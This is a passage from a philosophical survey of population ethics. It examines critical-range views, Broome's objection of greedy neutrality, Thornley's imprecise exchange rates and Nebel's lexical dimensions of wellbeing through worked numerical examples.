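Another possible conflict is between having more good lives and having more suffering in each. This might leave A unranked against a larger population with slightly more pain per life, and so block the Quantity sequence. But it doesn't block the change from A+ to B, because if everyone in both populations has the same good things, B has less total suffering than A+ and spreads it equally.

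Egalitarian Dominance rules out accepting that Roller-Coaster Z is better than A while denying that Drab Z is. Take a drab population of the same size as Roller-Coaster Z in which everyone has very low positive welfare, but slightly more than anyone in Roller-Coaster Z. By Egalitarian Dominance, this population is better than Roller-Coaster Z, so it is better than A.

The only escape is to deny that a drab life can be better than a roller-coaster life that is worth living. But a roller-coaster life whose suffering slightly outweighs its joys is surely worse than a drab life that is just worth living. With a few happy days added, the roller-coaster life could become just worth living and still be worse than the drab one. Denying this means claiming that a few happy days can turn a life that is worse than some drab lives into one that is worse than none, which comes close to denying Finite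 Fine-grainedness.

Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, builds a similar argument on Short-Lived Z. He argues that lives that differ only in length are precisely comparable, so Parfit has to accept that enough lives consisting of one minute of ecstasy are better than A. Adding a hundred drab years to each of these lives, and spreading the minute of ecstasy through them, takes nothing away from anyone, so the new population is better still. Parfit must then prefer to A a vast population whose lives are drab except for a total of one minute of ecstasy in a hundred years.

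Parfit thought that preferring Short-Lived Z to A was significantly less repugnant than the usual conclusion, but Fanciullo's final population is hard to tell apart from Drab Z. The argument's weak point is its assumption that shortening a life leaves its quality the same. Parfit's examples of the best things include deep friendships and bringing up children well, which don't fit into a minute. Fanciullo suggests giving each person the memories of a full life, but remembering bringing up a child is not the same as having done it. On Parfit's view, this sequence could therefore have gaps too. This reply does not help with Roller-Coaster Z, because its people live as long as those in A.

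### Rejecting Dominance Addition instead

Someone who finds Non-Elitism too plausible to give up could place the gap in the ranking between A and A+. A is perfectly equal and A+ is not, so one might think it permissible to prefer A. The gap would then come from a conflict between equality and welfare. Arrhenius and Stefánsson argue that this causes problems even when two populations are the same size. Suppose there are these three populations.

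| Population | Number of people | Welfare level |
|---|---|---|
| A′ | 1,000 | 10 |
| A′+ | 1,000, and 1,000 others | 12 for the first group, 20 for the others |
| B′ | 2,000 | 11 |

If inequality can leave A and A+ unranked, it seems that it can also leave some similar populations, A′ and A′+, unranked. B′ has no inequality and more people than A′, all of them better off, so it is at least as good as A′. If A′+ were better than B′, it would also be better than A′, by transitivity, but A′ and A′+ are unranked. So A′+ is not better than B′, although they are the same size and everyone in A′+ is better off than anyone in B′. This violates a weak form of the Pareto principle, which says that of two populations of the same size, one is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.

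A defender of the gap could say that one may prefer A because everyone in it has a fantastic life, not because it is equal. Nobody in A′ has a fantastic life, so this reason does not apply there, and preferring A for this reason would not violate the Pareto principle. Arrhenius and Stefánsson find it odd to permit this preference but forbid one based on equality, which many more people value. Their objection seems fair, because a theory that lets reasonable people weigh values differently needs to explain why they may not give equality this much weight.

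Critical-range views instead place the gaps in the ranking where people are added whose welfare lies in a certain range. Adding such a person makes a population neither better nor worse, even if nobody else is affected and quality is not in question.

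## How do critical-range views rank populations, and what do they avoid?

Critical-range views start from the idea that creating a person whose life would go moderately well is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality. He thinks Jan Narveson put it best when he said that we are in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". The intuition would justify economists in ignoring the descendants of people saved by safer roads, although the descendants' total welfare is usually much larger than that of the people saved.

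Broome argues that a crowded world can't be the only reason people are neutral about newcomers, because existing people use up resources too, and nobody concludes that we should stop keeping them alive.

The intuition that adding a person is neutral has limits. Adding a person whose life would be full of suffering makes the world worse, and adding one whose life would be extremely good may make it better. Broome calls the range between these extremes the neutral range.

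### Why the additions cannot all be equally good

Broome shows that there is at most one welfare level at which adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before, so "neutral" cannot have its obvious meaning, "equally good", throughout a range of levels. Suppose that four people exist, and that a fifth could exist at level 1 or at level 3, both in the neutral range. If both additions left the world exactly as good as before, the two five-person worlds would be equally good. But the world with the fifth person at level 3 is better, because it is better for her and no worse for anyone else.

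If a whole range of levels is neutral, the worlds with and without the extra person must be unranked against each other. The four-person world is unranked against both five-person worlds, even though one five-person world is better than the other. In the same way, x in Ann and Ben's table is unranked against both y and z.

The neutral levels can't have gaps between them either, as *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2025) proves. Suppose that levels 1 and 3 are neutral but level 2 is not. Then either adding a person at level 2 is at least as good as adding nobody, or the reverse. In the first case, adding her at level 3 is also at least as good as adding nobody, so level 3 is not neutral after all. In the second case, adding nobody is at least as good as adding her at level 1, so level 1 is not neutral. The proof assumes only that the ranking is transitive and that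 raising someone's welfare always gives an outcome at least as good as the original.

### The formula

Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed critical-level utilitarianism in 1984. It subtracts a fixed critical level c from each person's welfare and adds up the results. If wᵢ is the welfare of person i, the score of a population X is

V_c(X) = Σᵢ (wᵢ − c).

A life at welfare level zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it. With c = 0, the score is total welfare. With c = 4, adding a person at level 3 lowers the score by 1, even though her life is worth living.

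A critical-range view uses a range of critical levels and ranks X at least as good as Y if and only if V_c(X) ≥ V_c(Y) for every c in the range. Each critical level gives a complete ranking, so the levels in the range work like Sen's admissible weights. These rankings all compare people's welfare in the same way, but they differ in how well a new person's life must go before adding it improves the world.

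In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley compares one person at welfare level 5 with three people at welfare level 2, using a critical range from 0 to 4.

| Critical level | One life at 5 | Three lives at 2 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | three lives |
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | neither |
| 4 | 1 | −6 | one life |

Neither population scores at least as high as the other at every critical level in the range, so the view does not rank them. If the range ran from 1 to 4, the single life would be better.

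Comparing the extra welfare per extra person with the range gives the same result more quickly. A larger population is better than a smaller one if this figure is above the range, worse if it is below, and unranked if it is inside. Here the larger population has two more people and one more unit of welfare, or half a unit per extra person. This is inside the range from 0 to 4, so neither population is ranked above the other.

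Two populations of different sizes can never be equally good on this view, because their scores are equal at no more than one critical level. If the populations are the same size, the critical level cancels out and the one with more total welfare is better, so populations of the same size are always comparable.

### Repugnant and sadistic conclusions

Level 1 stands for a life barely worth living, level 100 for a wonderful life and level −100 for a terrible one. With a single critical level at 0, 101 lives at 1 are better than one life at 100. Trades of this kind lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. With a single critical level at 4, no number of lives at 1 can be better than one life at 100, because each life at 1 lowers the score by 3.

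But lowering the score in this way can rank a terrible life above many lives worth living. Thirty-five lives at 1 score −105, while one life at −100 scores −104. Critical-level utilitarianism with a positive critical level thus implies the Sadistic Conclusion, the claim that any population of awful lives is better than some population of good lives.

A range from 0 to 4 avoids both conclusions. At c = 0 the 101 lives at 1 score higher than the wonderful life, and at c = 4 they score lower, so the two populations are unranked. The 35 lives and the terrible one are unranked for the same reason. *Population Ethics*, an online survey of the main theories, says that in general the range should include lives that are neutral for the people living them and end where lives become clearly worthwhile.

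If the range started at 2, then 103 lives at 1 would be worse than the terrible life, since they would score lower at every critical level from 2 to 4. Because the range ends at 4, 97 lives at 5 are better than one life at 100. They score 97 against 96 at c = 4, and their lead is much larger at lower critical levels. So anyone who adopts this range must accept that, for any population of wonderful lives, a large enough population at level 5 is better.

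The view still implies weaker versions of both conclusions, with "not worse" in place of "better". For any population of wonderful lives, some population of lives barely worth living is not worse. For any population of awful lives, there is a population of good lives that the awful one is not worse than.

The first is more disappointing than absurd. Most people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion think that the wonderful lives are better, but a critical-range view does not rank them as better once the other population is large enough. The second is harder to accept. If one may choose any maximal option, one may create the terrible life instead of the 35 good ones. Yet 34 lives at 1 are better than the terrible life, so creating the terrible life becomes permissible when the alternative gains one more person whose life is worth living.

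The two conclusions also have mirror images that concern lives with welfare slightly below zero. The table shows which population is better in four comparisons, depending on the critical level or range.

| Comparison | Only 0 | Only 4 | 0 to 4 | −4 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one life at 100, or 101 lives at 1 | 101 lives | one life | unranked | unranked |
| one life at −100, or 35 lives at 1 | 35 lives | one life | unranked | unranked |
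| one life at −100, or 101 lives at −1 | one life | one life | one life | unranked |
| one life at 100, or 35 lives at −1 | one life | one life | one life | unranked |

With a range from 0 to 4, the 101 lives in the third row rank below a life of torment, though each is barely not worth living. Extending the range down to −4 prevents this. But it also removes the correct verdict in the last row, that the wonderful life is better than the 35 slightly bad lives, because at c = −4 the bad lives score 105 and the wonderful life scores 104. Widening the range never reverses a verdict, but it can replace even a correct one with incomparability.

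These gaps let such a view avoid the impossibility in Arrhenius's theorem by satisfying two of its conditions only in weakened form. With the range from 0 to 4, the view ranks populations of the same size by total welfare, so it satisfies the three conditions that compare them. It violates Quality Addition and Non-Sadism because enough people at very low positive levels are unranked against both wonderful lives and terrible ones, but it satisfies the weakened "not worse" versions of both. Unlike the simple ranking that also satisfies them, it ranks a billion wonderful lives above two billion lives of torment.

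### Lives at the ends of the range

Bossert and colleagues distinguish two theories that Qizilbash, Rabinowicz, Gustafsson and others had treated as the same. Critical-band utilitarianism, which Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson developed in the 1990s, compares scores with ≥, as the formula above does. Critical-range utilitarianism in the strict sense uses > when the populations differ in size. The two theories give different rankings only when two scores tie at an end of the range.

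If the critical range runs from 0 to 4, including both endpoints, adding a person at exactly 4 changes a population's score by 4 − c, which is positive for every critical level c below 4 and zero at 4. The new population is therefore better than the original with ≥, but the two are unranked with >. Similarly, adding a person at exactly 0 makes a population worse with ≥ and leaves the two populations unranked with >.

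With ≥, adding a person can leave a population unranked against the original only if that person's level is strictly between the ends of the range, so it makes no difference whether the range includes its ends. With >, adding a person at any level in the range has this effect, including any end that belongs to the range. The two theories therefore coincide only when the range excludes both ends. Thornley, who uses ≥, notes that adding a person at the lowest level in the range makes a population worse, and calls this strange but of little consequence.

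If the range excludes its lowest level and that level is zero, adding a life that is exactly neutral for the person living it makes the world worse. Bossert and colleagues favour excluding both ends of the range, because they think that if adding a person at some level is neither good nor bad, the same should be true at levels very close to it. Their argument is reasonable, but a range without its ends has this result whenever it starts at zero or above. Someone who accepts the argument and dislikes the result has to start the range below zero, and so accept that adding some people whose lives are slightly bad for them does not make the world worse.

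### What the range stands for

The formula does not explain why there should be a range. Blackorby and Donaldson introduced the range in 1992 after Broome objected that any single critical level would be hard to identify and justify. They and Bossert say little about which lives belong in the range, though they tentatively suggest that lives at the bottom are "barely satisfactory" and lives at the top "short of flourishing".

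Broome thinks that appealing to unranked outcomes here looks like a fudge. Sartre's student cannot rank his options because loyalty to his mother and loyalty to his country are different values, but adding a person involves one value at most. Broome's own view keeps the formula but leaves no outcomes unranked. He holds that there is just one critical level and that its location is vague. Bykvist (2007) notes that this level is higher than that of a life that is neutral for the person living it. So it is vague whether one life at 5 is better than three at 2, but they are definitely ranked. Broome has to give up the intuition of neutrality, since on his view adding a person almost always makes the world better or worse.

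Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, keeps the intuition and explains the gaps in the ranking by the preferences people may reasonably have. Some may prefer adding a person once her welfare exceeds 1, and others only once it exceeds 3. Each level in the range corresponds to one permissible ordering of worlds, as does each narrower range within it, for people who would rather not settle on a single level. In Thornley's example, people who set the level below 1/2 prefer the three lives and people who set it above 1/2 prefer the single life, so the two populations are on a par.

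Rabinowicz considers Broome's view dogmatic because it allows only one correct preference ordering of worlds, even if it is vague which ordering that is. Broome replies that opposite preferences are permissible in matters of taste but not about the moral value of the world. Rabinowicz's position is more convincing, at least about lives in the middle of the range, since it is hard to say what mistake someone makes by setting the level at 3 rather than 2. But it does not fully answer the charge of a fudge. Qizilbash points out in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality* that one can still ask why both preferences are permissible, and the answer may again have to appeal to some complexity in comparing worlds with different people in them.

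Qizilbash understands parity as rough equality. If a French meal and an Italian meal are roughly equal, improving one slightly may not make it the better meal, but improving it significantly will. On this account, lives in the range are merely satisfactory, while flourishing lives lie above it and miserable ones below.

Broome objects that this makes the range too narrow. If adding a person at level 1 is roughly equal to adding nobody, any significant improvement in her life should make the addition good. The range then cannot include both levels 1 and 3 if level 3 is significantly better. But most people think that adding people with very different lives can be neutral. Qizilbash answers that a wide variety of lives may count as merely satisfactory. Alternatively, a significant improvement in one person's life may not be a significant improvement in the world. The second reply works better,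 but it weakens the comparison with meals, because significantly improving one of two roughly equal meals does make it the better meal.

On all these views, a life in the range can be good for the person who lives it without making the world better, which produces the "not worse" version of the Sadistic Conclusion. Rabinowicz suggests removing this mismatch by treating the range as neutral for the person too. On his proposal, a life in the range is neither better nor worse for her than never existing, though some lives in the range are better for her than others. Broome avoids comparing a life with non-existence, but Rabinowicz thinks we can make the comparison by asking what to prefer for the person's own sake, as people do when they wish for someone's sake that he had never been born.

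Gustafsson defends a similar view in *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*. He adds a fourth category, "undistinguished" lives, to good, bad and neutral ones. He also posits a range for the moments within a life. Adding a moment in that range leaves the longer life unranked against the shorter one, whereas the basic formula ranks all lives against each other.

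If the range from 0 to 4 is neutral for the people in it, good lives are those above 4 and bad lives are those below 0. Any population of good lives scores above zero at every critical level in the range, and any population of bad lives scores below zero, so every population of good lives is better than every population of bad lives. The 35 lives at 1 are still unranked against the terrible life, but they no longer count as good. Gustafsson accepts a comparable result about very short lives. He thinks it shouldn't seem strange if enough undistinguished lives are unranked against many very bad ones.

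The Repugnant Conclusion becomes literally true again, because lives just above 4 are now barely good, and a large enough population of them is better than any population of wonderful lives. Rabinowicz (2022), in *Personalized Neutral-Range Utilitarianism with Incommensurable Lives*, argues that this is much less repugnant than it sounds, because barely good lives must be significantly better than bad ones. But the "not worse" version becomes more troubling. One life at 100 is still not better than 101 lives at 1, and lives at 1 are now not even barely good and are close to being bad. Rabinowicz admits this is harder to accept.

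## What do critical-range views cost, and do imprecise exchange rates cost less?

The "not worse" conclusions compare whole populations that someone might create from nothing, but most real choices also affect people who exist whatever happens. For these choices, critical-range views have an implication that Broome considers his most serious objection to them.

### Greedy neutrality

Thornley illustrates the problem with a critical range from 0 to 4. One person exists, at level 20. A change would lower her to 19 and add someone at level 2. The score falls from 16 to 13 if the critical level is 4, but rises from 20 to 21 if it is 0. The two outcomes are therefore unranked, although the change harms the only existing person and the newcomer's existence is neither good nor bad in itself.

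Broome calls this greedy neutrality, because the addition seems to swallow up and neutralise the loss. The outcomes are still unranked if she falls to 18 and two people join her at level 2, or if she falls to 17 and three people join her at that level. With enough newcomers, she could fall to any level without the change being worse.

The unranked zone grows with the number of newcomers. Suppose that the total welfare of existing people changes by D and that n people join them at level 2. With a critical level of c, the score changes by

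D + n(2 − c),

which is D + 2n at the bottom of the range and D − 2n at the top. The change is better if D is 2n or more, worse if D is −2n or less, and unranked against no change if D is in between.

| Newcomers at level 2 | Changes in existing people's total welfare that leave the options unranked |
|---|---|
| 1 | between −2 and 2 |
| 10 | between −20 and 20 |
| 1,000 | between −2,000 and 2,000 |

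Newcomers at other levels in the range shift this zone but don't change its width. If they are at level 3, for example, the zone runs from −3 to 1 per newcomer.

Adding people can neutralise gains as well as losses. Suppose a road-safety measure raises existing people's total welfare by 100, and the survivors will have 60 descendants at level 2. The zone then runs from −120 to 120. The gain of 100 falls inside it, so the measure is not an improvement. On a critical-range view, economists therefore cannot leave the descendants out of the calculation, even though the intuition of neutrality seemed to justify doing so.

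### Accepting greediness

Broome argues that changing the formula will not remove the greediness. Rabinowicz presents the argument with four worlds. Levels 1 and 3 are both neutral, and Cain exists in only two of the worlds.

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 3 | 3 | does not exist |

P and Q differ only in a neutral addition, so they are unranked. The same is true of S and R. R is better than Q, because Cain gains more than Eve loses and everyone ends up equal. P is better than S, because Eve is better off. If P were at least as good as R, P would be better than Q, which it isn't. If R were at least as good as P, R would be better than S, which it isn't. So P and R are unranked, although R is just P with Eve worse off and Cain added at a neutral level. The argument uses no scores, only transitivity and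 two ordinary judgements about populations of the same size. Anyone who accepts these premises and thinks that more than one level is neutral has to accept some greediness.

Rabinowicz is willing to accept greediness. He thinks Broome's objection relies on two meanings of "neutral". If a neutral addition left the world exactly as good as before, then combining it with a loss should make things worse. But the intuition of neutrality is only that the addition makes the world neither better nor worse, and this implies nothing about the result of combining it with something else. Gustafsson, whose view has the same implication for undistinguished lives, also accepts greediness, and Thornley reports that Johann Frick does too.

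Rabinowicz is right about the logic, and nobody could defend a neutral range in the stronger sense, since at most one level can be neutral in that sense. But we lose part of the intuition's appeal, which was that we could set new people aside and attend to the effects on everyone else. Broome says that adding a person seemed "not to have a value that counts against other values".

Broome's own view is no less greedy. If there is one critical level and its location is vague, then it is vague whether lowering Eve's wellbeing and adding Cain makes the world worse. Broome admits this, but he no longer claims that additions are neutral, so he does not have to explain how something neutral can cancel a loss.

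### Whether large policies are unranked

Greediness matters because it affects large populations as well as examples with three people. Suppose eight billion people exist whatever we do, and a policy would add a billion more people at level 2. With a range from 0 to 4, the policy is unranked against doing nothing unless it changes the welfare of the eight billion by an average of at least a quarter of a level. If it added 100 billion people over the coming centuries, the threshold would be 25 levels, a quarter of the way from a neutral life to a wonderful one.

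Broome's main example is global warming, which will kill many people and harm others, but will also change who is born and how many people there are. He finds it incredible that these harms might not make warming bad on the whole. Rabinowicz replies that Broome's theory does no better, since it would often make it vague whether such an event is bad. In Rabinowicz's example, two people fall from wellbeing levels 30 and 40 to level 3, and a hundred others come into existence at level 3. The change is an improvement if the critical level is 1 and a disaster if it is 3, so on Broome's view it is vague whether the change is good or bad. Broome concedes that choosing is just as hard on either account.

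Giving up the intuition of neutrality doesn't make such policies easier to assess. According to *John Broome, "Weighing Lives"*, Harvard's summary of one of his lectures, Broome thought we would then have to evaluate every future change in population, which might make problems like global warming intractable.

Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) are more optimistic, arguing in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that theories of population ethics that disagree in general may still recommend the same climate policy. Their example is investing in the education and status of young women in poor countries. They assume that this would improve people's lives, speed up economic growth and slow climate change. Women would choose to have fewer children this century, but the lower risk from climate change would mean more good lives later. Total and average welfare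 would both rise, so total and average utilitarians would favour the investment.

They do not apply this argument to critical ranges, but it extends to them if average welfare is already at or above the top of the range. A population's score at a given critical level is the number of people times the amount by which their average welfare exceeds that level. If the number and the average both rise, the score rises at every level in the range, so critical-range views would favour the investment too.

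The agreement disappears when population size and average welfare move in opposite directions. Suppose one population has ten billion people at level 20 and another has nine billion at level 22. With a critical level of 0, the larger population scores 200 billion against 198 billion, but with a critical level of 4 it scores 160 billion against 162 billion, so a critical range that includes both levels leaves the two unranked. Arrhenius and colleagues accept that there may be no available climate policy that every theory ranks highest. They add that a politician who has to compromise needs to know how much worse the next-best policy is, which agreement about the best policy does not settle.

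They also suggest requiring the principles of population ethics to hold only up to some enormous population size, since every practical choice concerns a limited number of people. One could then rank populations by total welfare up to that size and give additional people less weight beyond it, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit stated it. But they point out that if the bound is 10⁵⁸ people and a wonderful life is worth a hundred lives barely worth living, even 10⁵⁶ wonderful lives are no better than some permitted population of lives barely worth living. A bound would also do little about greediness, since 100 billion newcomers, far fewer than 10⁵⁸, are already enough to neutralise very large losses.

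### Lives with nothing in them

Thornley sharpens the objection by considering blank lives, which contain nothing good or bad, such as a life spent entirely in dreamless sleep. Suppose the critical range runs from −4 to 4 and a blank life is at level 0. Take a million people at level 100 and add n blank lives. With a critical level of 4, this population scores 96 million minus 4n, while a million people at level −100 score −104 million. If n is more than 50 million, the wonderful and blank lives together score lower, so they are not better than a million lives of torment.

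Raising the bottom of the range to 0 does not help, because the top is still 4. Each blank life lowers the score there by 4, so the same number of blank lives has the same effect. Lives slightly better than blank can have it too. If we add 67 million people at level 1, who experience a little happiness and nothing bad, to the million wonderful lives, the result is again not better than the million lives of torment, even though one population contains only good things and the other only bad things. If the range lies below 0 instead, adding enough lives with a little suffering and nothing good to the tormented population can prevent it from being worse than the wonderful one.

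Thornley calls this Maximal Greediness, and it arises wherever the range is placed. A range contains more than one level, so it must include some lives slightly better than blank or some slightly worse. Rabinowicz's point about the meaning of "neutral" is a weaker defence here, because it explains how a neutral addition can cancel a loss but not why a life with some happiness and no suffering should count as neutral.

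### Jumps between nearly identical lives

Thornley's next objection concerns small differences between lives. It uses a long life with extreme highs and lows, and a series of copies, each with one more hangnail's worth of pain than the last. If there is a single critical level, then at some point in the series one more hangnail takes a life from above that level to at or below it. One life without that hangnail is then better than any number of lives with it.

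A range softens this result. Compare one life at 4.01 with two at 3.99.

| Critical level | One life at 4.01 | Two lives at 3.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.01 | 7.98 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The two populations are unranked, so the single life at 4.01 is not better. But no number of lives at 3.99 is better than the single life either, because they always score lower at the critical level of 4.

Thornley objects to where such a jump occurs, not to the jump itself. A series of lives could begin with hours of pure happiness, get shorter by a second at a time until only a blank life, a moment of dreamless sleep, is left, and then add suffering a second at a time. One would expect jumps only on either side of the blank life, where happiness runs out and suffering begins. A critical range covers more than one life in the series, so it also puts a jump somewhere else. There will be a life of pure happiness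 that no number of lives a second shorter are better than, however many more hours of happiness they contain in total, or a similar jump between two lives of pure suffering.

### Two lives that the range cannot leave unranked

Thornley thinks critical-range views also leave too few pairs unranked. Since they rank all populations of the same size, they also rank any two lives. Thornley supposes that neither a turbulent life nor a drab one of muzak and potatoes is better than the other. Adding ketchup improves the drab life but doesn't make it better than the turbulent one. By the small improvement argument, the original two lives are unranked, because if they were equally good, the ketchup would make the drab life better than the turbulent one.

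Defenders of critical ranges have other explanations for such pairs. Rabinowicz appeals again to permissible preferences, and Gustafsson's range for moments leaves some lives of different lengths unranked. But Gustafsson's view still ranks any two lives of the same length, and the drab and turbulent lives could be equally long. This objection will not move someone who thinks that hard comparisons between lives are merely vague. It is more troubling for people whose reason for supporting critical ranges is that they already believe in real gaps, since the range explains only gaps between populations of different sizes.

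### Imprecise exchange rates

Thornley's alternative starts from trade-offs within a single life. In one example, a child may have jelly only if she eats a hundred peas. Even though she knows exactly how both will taste, accepting the trade may be neither better nor worse for her than refusing it, and this may remain so if one pea is removed. Thornley concludes that there is no precise rate at which the good of the jelly offsets the bad of the peas.

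The Imprecise Exchange Rates View therefore represents a life by several numbers, one for each kind of good or bad in it. In the simplest version these are its happiness h and its suffering s. If happiness has weight p, suffering has weight 1 − p, and the value of the life is

p × h − (1 − p) × s.

The value of a population is the sum of the values of its lives. One life or population is at least as good as another if and only if its value is at least as great at every admissible weight. These weights set how much the good things in a single life count against the bad, whereas Sen's convert one person's welfare into another's.

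Suppose p can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and compare a life at (4, 1) with a more eventful one at (10, 6).

| Weight on happiness | (4, 1) | (10, 6) | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | (4, 1) |
| about 0.45 | 1.27 | 1.27 | neither |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3.6 | (10, 6) |

The lives remain unranked after a small improvement to the eventful one. Raising its happiness from 10 to 11 makes it better than it was, but at a weight of 0.4 it still has a lower value than the quiet life. It becomes better than the quiet life once its happiness reaches 11.5.

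A blank life is at (0, 0), so its value is zero at every weight. A life is good if it is better than a blank one, which with these weights means that it contains some happiness and at least one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. It is bad if it contains some suffering and at most two thirds as much happiness. Any other life except a blank one is unranked against a blank life. If someone's suffering is fixed at 6, her life is bad with happiness of 4 or less, good with 9 or more, and neither in between. If her suffering is 0.02, about as much as a hangnail causes, the limits are roughly 0.013 and 0.03. The neutral band is wide for lives with a lot of happiness and suffering, and it shrinks to nothing as lives approach blankness.

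### Which objections it meets

This shape answers the objection about blank lives, because adding them leaves a population exactly as good as before and so can't neutralise anything. Adding lives with some happiness and no suffering always makes a population better, since they have positive value at every weight, while adding lives with some suffering and no happiness always makes it worse.

The view also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, even in its "not worse" form. A life makes the world better exactly when it is good for the person living it, because both depend on the same comparison with a blank life. The terrible life is now worse than 35 lives barely worth living, whereas a critical range left the two options unranked.

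Hangnails also matter less with imprecise exchange rates. Suppose one person is at (9, 9) and a hangnail would take her to (9, 9.02). One life without the hangnail is unranked against two lives with it, since the pair has a lower value at a weight of 0.4 and a higher value at 0.6. One life without a hangnail can be better than any number of lives with it only if the lives are nearly blank. Weaker jumps remain in turbulent lives. At a weight of 0.5, the life at (9, 9) has a value of zero and each life with the hangnail has a value slightly below zero, so no number of lives with the hangnail is better than the single life without it. Lives of pure happiness have no such jumps between them, because enough slightly shorter lives are always better than one longer life.

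The view is still greedy about ordinary lives, which contain both good and bad. Suppose the existing person in Thornley's first example has happiness of 20 and no suffering. Her happiness then falls to 19, and a person is added at (6, 6).

| Weight on happiness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 12.6 |

The outcomes are unranked, as they were with the critical range. Adding 84 million people at (6, 6) to a million people at (100, 0) produces a population that is not better than a million people at (0, 100). Thornley thinks this is correct, because a life can neutralise good only if it contains something bad, and can neutralise bad only if it contains something good. This restriction improves on Maximal Greediness, but it matters less for climate policy, because everyone such a policy adds will have a life that contains both.

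Imprecise exchange rates make some other comparisons harder. A life at (1, 0) is good and a life at (8, 7) is neither good nor bad, yet the two are unranked. Thornley accepts this, arguing that no small improvement to either life would settle which is better. Policies that affect only existing people can also produce unranked outcomes. If everyone moved from (4, 1) to (10, 6), the new outcome would be neither better nor worse, whereas a critical-range view would give each life a single welfare level and rank the two outcomes by total welfare.

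### The Repugnant Conclusion again

The view also implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion that critical ranges avoid. Lives at (1, 0) are good, so enough of them are better than any population of wonderful lives. For example, 101 of them are better than one life at (100, 0) at every weight. Similarly, enough lives at (0, 1) are worse than any population of awful lives. Yet the two kinds of life hardly differ if one has a gumdrop's worth of pleasure and the other a hangnail's worth of pain.

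Thornley replies that we picture lives at (1, 0) wrongly. Any human being who lived on muzak and potatoes would be bored, but a life at (1, 0) contains no boredom. We should imagine dreamless sleep and a single gumdrop's worth of pleasure. Denying that such lives are good would also bring back Maximal Greediness. The Repugnant Conclusion also does not follow for lives in which happiness only roughly balances suffering. For example, no number of lives at (6, 5) is better than a wonderful life, because lives at (6, 5) have negative value at a weight of 0.4.

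This is a good reply about human lives, but the lives in Parfit's Drab Z contain nothing bad, so on Thornley's view a large enough Drab Z is better than A. Whether that is easier to accept than Maximal Greediness depends on how much one values small pleasures like gumdrops. Many people reject the Repugnant Conclusion because Z lacks the best things in life, and Z still lacks them if we imagine its people asleep.

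### Several dimensions of wellbeing

Nebel also thinks that the solution lies in the different things that make lives good. In his 2015 thesis, he proposed that if two options are on a par, each must be better than the other in some way. Critical-range views violate this condition, because adding a good life does not seem to make the world worse in any way. Nebel denies that the condition is met when the larger population is better according to some critical levels and worse according to others. He argues that scoring higher at some critical level is not a way of being better, just as a pundit's high opinion of a president does not make the president better at the job in any respect.

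Thornley's view satisfies the constraint. If one life has at least as much happiness as another and no more suffering, it is at least as good at every weight. So when two lives are unranked, one must contain both more happiness and more suffering than the other. This conflict between two values explains the gaps in the ranking, which answers Broome's charge that they are a fudge.

Nebel (2022) uses the dimensions for a different purpose in *Totalism without Repugnance*, which begins with an example from J. M. E. McTaggart. One creature lives for a million years with knowledge, virtue and love. Another, which resembles an oyster, feels only a slight excess of pleasure over pain but lives much longer. McTaggart thought that the oyster's life would be better if it were long enough. Thornley's view implies the same if the oyster's pleasure is unmixed with pain, since enough happiness outweighs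 any fixed amount at every weight.

One response is that each extra year of pleasure adds less value than the one before. Nebel doubts that this holds for a creature that never gets bored and remembers nothing. The idea is less plausible for populations, because the value of creating someone would then depend on how many people live on distant planets.

He suggests instead that wellbeing has an important dimension, which might include friendship and knowledge, and a trivial one, which might include mild sensory pleasures. The trivial dimension only breaks ties, as in the lexical view that Thornley tested against risk, so this view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It also implies that the oyster's life is worse than the other creature's, however long the oyster lives. Likewise, if horrible lives are bad in important ways and lives nearly worth living are bad only in trivial ones, the horrible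 lives are always worse.

This ranking is complete. Nebel rejects its simple form because it allows the smallest amount of an important good to outweigh any amount of a trivial one. He develops a less extreme version, which he calls the lexical-threshold view, and his thesis recommends adding parity to such views.

A population whose lives contain only a trace of the important goods could also bring back the Repugnant Conclusion. Nebel replies that these goods may not come in traces. Perhaps what matters is whether a person is autonomous enough, or perhaps a life counts as good in the important ways only if it combines several goods, such as close relationships and real accomplishment. Even a life that barely qualifies would then be quite good. But on the simple version of the view, such a sharp requirement makes one life that just meets it better than any number of lives that just miss it,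 which is the kind of jump Thornley objected to.

One could also combine Nebel's dimensions with Thornley's weights by letting the weight on the important dimension range from one half up to, but not including, 1. Lives with only trivial pleasures then have positive value at every weight, so adding them always improves the world and they cannot neutralise anything good. Yet however many there are, some admissible weight is close enough to 1 to make a population of excellent lives more valuable. The Repugnant Conclusion is then false, though its "not worse" version remains. But the view also implies that if one person misses a single conversation with a friend, no amount of mild pleasure for any number of other people can make the outcome better.

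## How should one choose between unranked options, with and without risk?

Critical ranges and imprecise exchange rates leave many policies unranked, but governments still have to adopt or reject them. Anyone whose ranking does not compare its top options with each other needs a further rule for choosing. Philosophers have proposed several, and two of the simplest disagree even with only three options and no risk.

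### Unbeaten options and options that come first

Sen's rule allows any maximal option. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which allows an option only if it comes first on at least one admissible ranking. Leaving ties aside, the two rules agree when there are only two options, because an option that the other doesn't beat must come first on some admissible ranking.

Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023) describes a case in which they differ. Mira loves marbles and matchsticks and has a few of each. She could gain four matchsticks by giving up two marbles, or gain four marbles by giving up two matchsticks. She doesn't prefer either trade to keeping what she has, or keeping what she has to either trade. Suppose that each admissible ranking gives matchsticks some weight between 0 and 1, and marbles the rest.

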